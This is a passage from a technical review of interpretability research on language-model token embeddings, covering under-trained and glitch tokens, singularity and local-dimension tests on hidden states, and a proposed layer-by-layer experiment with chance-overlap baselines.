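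After a fixed prefix such as "We rowed to the river", the token "bank" has exactly one hidden state, so its senses do not split into separate points. If the layers act as a homeomorphism on the token subspace, both sheets remain attached to that state, although the layers may squeeze the financial sheet until no distance-based test can detect it. Scott and colleagues compare one word across two contexts, and each context has its own one-step map. Their distances measure how far these maps differ at "bank", not what either map does to nearby words in the embedding space.

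### Under-trained tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often on different data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models produce nonsense. Researchers often call such tokens "glitch tokens", but use the name for two different groups.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses embeddings to find under-trained tokens. Each training step lowers the probability of tokens that are not the right answer, which pushes the output vectors of all unseen tokens in a similar direction. For models that use one matrix for input and output, such as GPT-2, Land and Bartolo measure how closely each token's vector points in the average direction of known unused tokens. For models with separate matrices, they look for short input vectors, because an unseen token's input vector typically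 stays at its small starting value or shrinks under weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

They then take the 2 per cent of tokens that look most suspicious and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 per cent or more. This typically confirms between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred. Testing the whole OLMo vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were already on the shortlist.

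Under-trained tokens can account for very little of the cluster of short vectors that Quemy found in GPT-2. The shortest tenth of the vocabulary has about 5,000 tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT-2 XL.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) defines glitch tokens by behaviour alone. Zhang, Bai and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens once and counted every failure as a glitch token, which gave 6,425. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base version of that model, so most of the 6,425 are probably not under-trained in their sense. A model can fail to repeat a token for other reasons, such as dropping a leading space.

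Zhang and colleagues compared activations for glitch tokens with those for an equal number of normal tokens. Attention weights and the internal values of the MLP differed between the groups, most of all in layers 19 to 31 of 32. The researchers describe this as a small disturbance that grows as it passes through the model. A simpler explanation is that glitch tokens are by definition those that lead to a different kind of output, so the activations that help produce that output must differ somewhere before the end. The late layers would show this difference even if the tokens' embeddings were ordinary.

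Their repair experiment is better evidence that the abnormal activations matter. They adjusted MLP values in later layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) to resemble those of normal tokens, which repaired an average of 50.06 per cent of glitch tokens across five models. For about half the tokens, then, those layers still held enough information to identify the token, so earlier layers had not irreversibly merged it with its neighbours. Repair was less effective when they changed the layers closest to the output.

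Recent work has focused on finding and repairing these tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to a lack of training examples, and reviews methods that search for tight clusters in the embeddings or for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights, so the early layers have to assemble the word from its pieces. *TIDE* reports that some poorly trained tokens have nearly indistinguishable hidden states. This is still the closest result to a measurement of their neighbourhoods, and it suggests that tokens which start out almost identical can stay that way through the layers.

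### Overlap with irregular tokens

No published study appears to have measured how many under-trained tokens fail the smoothness tests, so evidence about under-trained tokens applies to irregular tokens only by analogy. The two groups are easy to confuse because they are similar in size.

| Model | Irregular tokens (Robinson and colleagues) | Confirmed under-trained tokens (Land and Bartolo) |
|---|---|---|
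| GPT-2 | 68 (smallest version) | 49 (Medium), 67 (XL) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 53 (version 0.3) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 | 14 |

The published examples suggest little overlap between under-trained tokens and tokens at singularities. Land and Bartolo's examples for GPT-2 are mostly pieces of usernames and web code, such as "TheNitrome" and "InstoreAndOnline", and for Pythia they are "FFIRMED", "taxp" and "affidav". None of these is on Robinson and colleagues' lists, which include words that are common in any model's training data, such as "Disney", "playground" and "chairman". Their list for Mistral has two tokens that are more likely to be under-trained, a control character and a token for a single byte, since both types often go unused in training.

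A full comparison would need only the two complete lists for the same version of a model. Two unrelated groups of this size in GPT-2 would rarely share even one token, so two or three shared tokens would be notable. Chance alone would produce a large overlap under Zhang and colleagues' broader definition. If a fifth of Mistral's vocabulary failed the repetition test, as in Llama 2, about 8 of its 40 irregular tokens would count as glitch tokens even if irregularity were unrelated to the failures.

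## Testing persistence in responses and hidden states

If singularities in the embedding matrix reach a model's output, they should be detectable in its responses. Robinson and colleagues tested this on Llemma-7B. They could compare the shape they recovered from responses with the original because the model's embedding matrix is public.

### Rebuilding Llemma's token subspace from its responses

They used each of the model's 32,016 tokens as a prompt on its own, clearing the context window each time. They repeated each query to estimate the probabilities of the tokens in the responses, and treated these probabilities as the prompt token's new coordinates. They then estimated local dimension again by counting neighbours. Collecting the responses took 13 hours on a laptop, and estimating the dimensions took three hours on a desktop.

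Their embedding theorem calls for at least 57 numbers per token here. They tried three ways of collecting them.

| Option | Response length | Probabilities recorded | Numbers per token | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tokens | The three highest at each position, ignoring which tokens they belong to | 90 | 32,016 |
| 2 | 30 tokens | Every vocabulary token, combined over the whole response | 32,016 | 200 |
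| 3 | 1 token | Every vocabulary token | 32,016 | 200 |

Options 2 and 3 require a lot of computation, so Robinson and colleagues compared all three options on a sample of 100 tokens from the whole vocabulary and 100 whose dimension in the embedding matrix was below 5. The three options gave similar results. Each recovered the difference between the two groups, although the estimates were biased and more scattered than those from the embeddings.

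Robinson and colleagues used option 1 for the full vocabulary. The resulting dimensions resemble Llemma's large-radius dimensions, not its very high small-radius ones. With option 1, isolated tokens, which have almost no neighbours in the embedding matrix and a dimension below 1, also had clearly lower dimensions than the rest. Robinson and colleagues conclude that small-scale variation between embeddings is mostly noise with little effect on the responses.

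The estimates are also biased towards about 10, which the paper attributes to random sampling. This makes the agreement across the full vocabulary weaker evidence, because the median large-radius dimension in Llemma is 11, and a method that returned roughly 10 for every token would match the centre of that distribution without measuring anything about individual tokens. The low-dimensional and isolated tokens are better evidence, since the bias pulls their estimates away from the values that would show agreement.

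The changes of slope that suggested strata in the embedding matrix were not clear in the responses. In the embedding matrix, the curve for "}" at the start of a word has sharp corners and a vertical stretch at a radius of about 1.2. The curve from the responses matches the slope at larger radii but has no clear corners. Robinson and colleagues therefore assigned each token a single dimension.

This loss is weak evidence of smoothing, because the corner may have come from rounding rather than real structure. They interpret the vertical stretch as a high-dimensional sphere around the token, but in 2024 they suspected that rounding had put many of Llemma's tokens at equal distances.

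Sampling noise could also hide a real corner. If every recorded probability is near 0.3 and comes from 100 repeated queries, each has a typical error of 0.046. Over 90 coordinates, these errors alone would put two tokens with identical true probabilities about 0.6 apart, and neighbour counts could not reveal structure smaller than that.

Option 1 itself adds a distortion, because it keeps only the sorted probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 after one token, and the reverse after another, both tokens get the same coordinates at that position. Sorting folds the space where the two probabilities are equal, so the measurement isn't smooth there, although the theorem requires it to be. Other positions may separate the two tokens, but the fold can still change the neighbour counts.

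Robinson and colleagues checked only whether dimension persists, and left other topological features to future work. They did not run a smoothness test on the response coordinates. Their experiment is evidence that large-scale differences in dimension persist from the embedding matrix to the output when the prompt is a single token, but it doesn't show what happens to an irregular token.

### Do irregular tokens make answers less stable?

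In their study of irregular tokens, Robinson and colleagues make a prediction that researchers could test without access to hidden states. If two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains an irregular token, they expect responses to that prompt to be less stable and to vary more when the query is repeated. They did not test this but suggested it as future work, and no published study appears to have tested it since.

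The reasoning behind the prediction has a gap, because a token's irregularity comes from how other tokens lie around it, while a model's response depends on how its layers act on the vectors in the prompt. If the layers doubled every vector, a token where two lines of tokens cross would give as stable a result as any other token on those lines. A token also has the same embedding every time it appears in a prompt, so ordinary use never shifts it towards a neighbour.

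Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a formula that helps to identify what would have to differ. They treat the log probability of the next token as a function of the prompt's vectors and approximate it to first order. For two prompts x and x′ with the same meaning, this gives approximately

|log p(x′) − log p(x)| ≤ ‖gradient of log p at x‖ · ‖x′ − x‖

The bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. By this formula, an irregular token would allow larger changes if the gradient there is steeper or its synonyms lie further away. Training might produce steep gradients where tokens with different uses lie close together, because the model has to respond to them differently. But tokens with different uses could also lie close together on a smooth surface.

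Variation between repeated runs comes instead from the random sampling of each output token. Ten runs will usually start with the same token if that token has a probability of 0.99, and will often start differently if five tokens have 0.2 each. An irregular token in the prompt would increase this variation only by making the probabilities more even. If the model always picks the most probable token, the variation disappears apart from small numerical effects, however irregular the prompt is.

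Recent work offers ways to measure stability. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds small random changes to the embeddings and records how much the probability of each generated token varies. Most tokens in a response are insensitive to these changes, so an average over a long answer could hide a strong effect at a few positions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures how well a next-token prediction withstands changes to the hidden state. Researchers could compare either measure between irregular tokens and similar regular ones. They would need to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, since Liu and Chu found that the template around a question typically affects the model's output scores more than the question does.

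Such a comparison could easily miss a real effect. If the published p-values are uncorrected, about 50 of GPT-2's 68 irregular tokens could be false positives. Suppose those 50 have no effect and the other 18 reduce stability by one standard deviation. The group's average would shift by 0.26 of a standard deviation. That is about 1.5 standard errors with 68 controls, which is too small to distinguish from noise, and about 2.1 with 680 controls.

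### A transformer trained to play a game

Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, counted neighbours inside a transformer that was not a language model. They used reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through rewards, to train a small network to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Its "tokens" are images of the game. An image network turns each image into 256 numbers, which then pass through two transformer layers.

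They measured the space at the first of these layers, using about 4,500 images from 250 games. They also call this the token embedding space, so it is unclear whether the vectors come from before or after the layer's attention and MLP blocks. Either way, they measured only one stage, so they could not compare an image's neighbourhood before and after a layer.

Local dimension ranged from about 6 to 21 and tended to be higher for images with many spotlights. In two games they examined step by step, it also rose around the time the agent collected a coin. They plotted growth curves for eight images, two from each of four dimension ranges. In four of the curves, the slope falls and then rises again, which counts against a fibre bundle. They report no significance test for these rises, so four out of eight is not comparable with GPT-2's 19 fibre-bundle rejections among 50,257 tokens. Successive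 images from one game are also very similar, and the resulting uneven density could bend the curves.

Curry and colleagues argue that a stratified space fits these results better than a manifold. They prove that such spaces can produce almost any growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes. Their explanation is therefore possible, but hardly any growth curve could count against it.

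A follow-up paper, *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026), examined the initial embedding layer of a similar network and tried several methods on known shapes, including a two-dimensional room with a one-dimensional corridor attached. At the junction, the slope was close to 2, the same as in the middle of the room, so the dimension estimate missed the singular point. When measured from a point in the corridor, the slope rose, as it does from a point on the thread glued to a sheet. Tests on later layers of language models should therefore also examine the tokens around a suspected singularity.

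Curry and Speranzon also used HADES, a program that looks for singularities directly. It located the singular points in the known shapes and flagged points at a narrow neck in the network's embeddings. However, they first had to reduce the vectors from 256 coordinates to 100. Even after this reduction, HADES ran out of memory on another version of the game with about 12,000 distinct vectors, roughly a quarter of the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

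These networks show that researchers can look for irregular growth curves in a transformer's internal vectors. But they offer little evidence about tokens such as "ember", because game images vary almost continuously as the agent moves, while a vocabulary is a fixed list.

### A direct test at every layer

*Curved Inference* (2025) proposes following tokens with singular embeddings through varied prompts, to find out whether some contexts neutralise their irregularity and others amplify it. The one-step map, which gives every vocabulary token a hidden state after the same prefix, makes a systematic version possible:

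1. Choose about 20 prefixes, including ordinary sentences, random tokens and openings such as "The next word is", after which many different tokens could follow.
2. Run every token in the vocabulary after each prefix and store its hidden state at every layer.
3. Repeat the smoothness tests at each layer.
4. Compare the tokens that were irregular in the embedding matrix with matched controls.

The first two steps are practical. Nikolaou and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary after each of ten prompts, and they ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, so storing its embeddings and hidden states for the whole vocabulary would take about 2 gigabytes per prefix.

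Calculating distances would take longer. Twelve layers and 20 prefixes give 240 point clouds. Robinson and colleagues needed 12 hours per model on a desktop processor, so at that rate all 240 would take 120 days, though a graphics processor would be much faster. Testing only the 68 irregular tokens and ten controls for each would take about 43 hours on the desktop processor. This would show whether known irregular tokens persist, but could miss new ones that appear in later layers.

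If singularities persist visibly, the same tokens should keep failing the test. If the layers smooth the singularities out, the failure rate among these tokens should fall towards the rate among the controls. Persistent failures would count against Mabrok's view that hidden states become smooth from the first layer onward, but would not refute it, because Mabrok's manifold contains the states from all contexts, and a singular shape can lie inside a smooth one, just as two crossing lines lie in a plane.

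The controls should have similar frequency and vector length to the irregular tokens, because common tokens receive more training and GPT-2's short vectors crowd together near the origin. They should also match in word class. Vallisa and colleagues found that dimension rises and falls earlier for function words than for content words, so a difference in grammar could otherwise look like an effect of irregularity. Controls should come from outside the irregular token's immediate neighbourhood, because a nearby token may have a break in its curve for the same reason.

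Passing the original test doesn't prove that a control is smooth, so artificial data would also help. Because the layers can process any vector in place of an embedding, researchers could send a smooth artificial cloud through them and measure how often the test wrongly rejects it at each depth. They could then add a crossing to the cloud and check whether the test detects it. If the test can't detect a known crossing at layer 10, a lack of rejections there is weak evidence about "Xan".

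### Choosing the distance

Robinson and colleagues used Euclidean distance, so a direct comparison should start with it. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it better reflects the normalised input to an attention or MLP block. The two measures can give different neighbours, and the difference may change with depth.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) measures how a vector's length depends on its direction in five models, including GPT-2. In the early layers, vectors that point in a similar direction to a function word's vector tend to be short, but in deeper layers this pattern changes and can reverse. For the tokens with the strongest effect, similarity in direction to that one token accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in length across a text. Two tokens with equally long embeddings may therefore have hidden states of very different lengths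 in later layers. Researchers should report both distances and check whether irregular tokens and controls still have similar lengths at each layer.

Mabrok suggests a distance based on the model's predictions. For a small step δ from a hidden state, the squared length is

δᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W δ

where W is the output matrix, p lists the next-token probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. A step that leaves the predictions unchanged has length zero. This distance suits the final layer best, where W acts on the state directly. It would show whether an irregularity affects the output, but it could miss one that is present in the hidden states and has no effect on the next token.

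A few very large coordinates can distort either of the usual distances. If 767 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 10,000, the last accounts for about 93 per cent of the average squared distance, so the cloud would look almost like a line at large radii. If the large coordinate has the same value for every token, it shifts every point equally and distorts only cosine similarity. Repeating the test after scaling every coordinate to the same variance would reveal such effects. This scaling can't remove a crossing or a cusp, but it can change whether one is visible.

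The test should set its range of radii by neighbour count, because distances grow with depth. Results from the game support this choice. When Curry and colleagues used a fixed range of radii, the estimates reached 45 and some images had too few neighbours to measure. With the range set from the 50th to the 90th neighbour, almost no estimates exceeded 21.

Uneven density would remain a problem with any of these distances, so a second method would be useful. In *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026) find the average direction from a point to its neighbours, then calculate the share of neighbours that lie on that side of the point. The share is about a half inside a smooth surface, nearly 1 at an edge and about three quarters near a crossing. On a disc whose centre was nine times sparser than its outer part, the method separated the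 edge from the interior perfectly, while several density-based methods did slightly worse than chance. Hickok and colleagues also applied their methods to hidden states in open-weight language models. But with many coordinates, crossings can score as high as edges, so a high score would not identify the type of irregularity.

### Separating attention, the MLP and training

Testing the residual stream after each attention and MLP update would show where an irregularity appears or disappears, without changing the model. If "Xan" still fails the test after attention in layer 3 but passes after that layer's MLP, the MLP update changed the result.

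Skipping a block shows how later layers depend on it. Researchers could skip attention at the last position only, which leaves the prefix states unchanged. But the later layers would receive inputs unlike those in training, and any change in the neighbourhood could come from this mismatch. A less disruptive check is to run the model normally and subtract one block's update from the final sum. This removes the block's direct contribution but keeps the updates that later blocks computed in response to it.

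Training checkpoints could show whether irregularities arise first in the embeddings or in later layers. The embeddings are random before training, so testing them would also show how often the test rejects falsely. Pythia has public checkpoints but is a poor candidate, because Pythia-6.9B has hardly more rejections than chance would produce. Researchers could instead choose a model with clearer irregular tokens, train it from scratch, and save its weights regularly.

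### How many shared tokens chance would produce

Two unrelated lists of 68 GPT-2 tokens, one from the embedding matrix and one from a later layer, would share 68 × 68 / 50,257 = 0.092 tokens on average. The table gives the probability of larger overlaps and how many of the 240 comparisons in the proposed test would reach them by chance.

| Shared tokens | Probability in one comparison | Expected number among 240 comparisons |
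|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 8.8% | 21 |
| At least 2 | 0.39% | 0.9 |
| At least 3 | 0.011% | 0.03 |

Random lists would share two tokens at one layer after one prefix about once in the whole experiment, so such a result would mean little, but three shared tokens would be hard to explain by chance.

This baseline is too low if both lists favour the same kind of token. If all the failures came from a group of 2,000 rare word fragments, two otherwise unrelated lists of 68 would share 2.3 tokens on average. The overlap therefore needs to exceed what lists drawn from tokens of similar frequency, length and word class would produce.

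Even a large overlap could have a trivial cause. If a layer moved every token by the same vector, all distances would stay the same, so all 68 tokens would fail again, including the 50 or so that may have failed by chance. The overlap would show that the layer had preserved the arrangement of points, but not that the arrangement contained a singularity.

Researchers could split the vocabulary at random to help distinguish breaks in the underlying shape from those caused by an accidental arrangement of neighbours. They could identify irregular tokens using one half as neighbours, then retest those tokens in the same embedding matrix using the other half. Breaks in the underlying shape should reappear more often than accidental ones, which should rarely reappear with different neighbours. Uneven density could also make breaks reappear.

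The retest would also provide a baseline for the later layers. If only 30 per cent of the irregular tokens fail again in the embedding matrix itself, then a 30 per cent failure rate among them at layer 12, with the same second half as neighbours, would not indicate smoothing.
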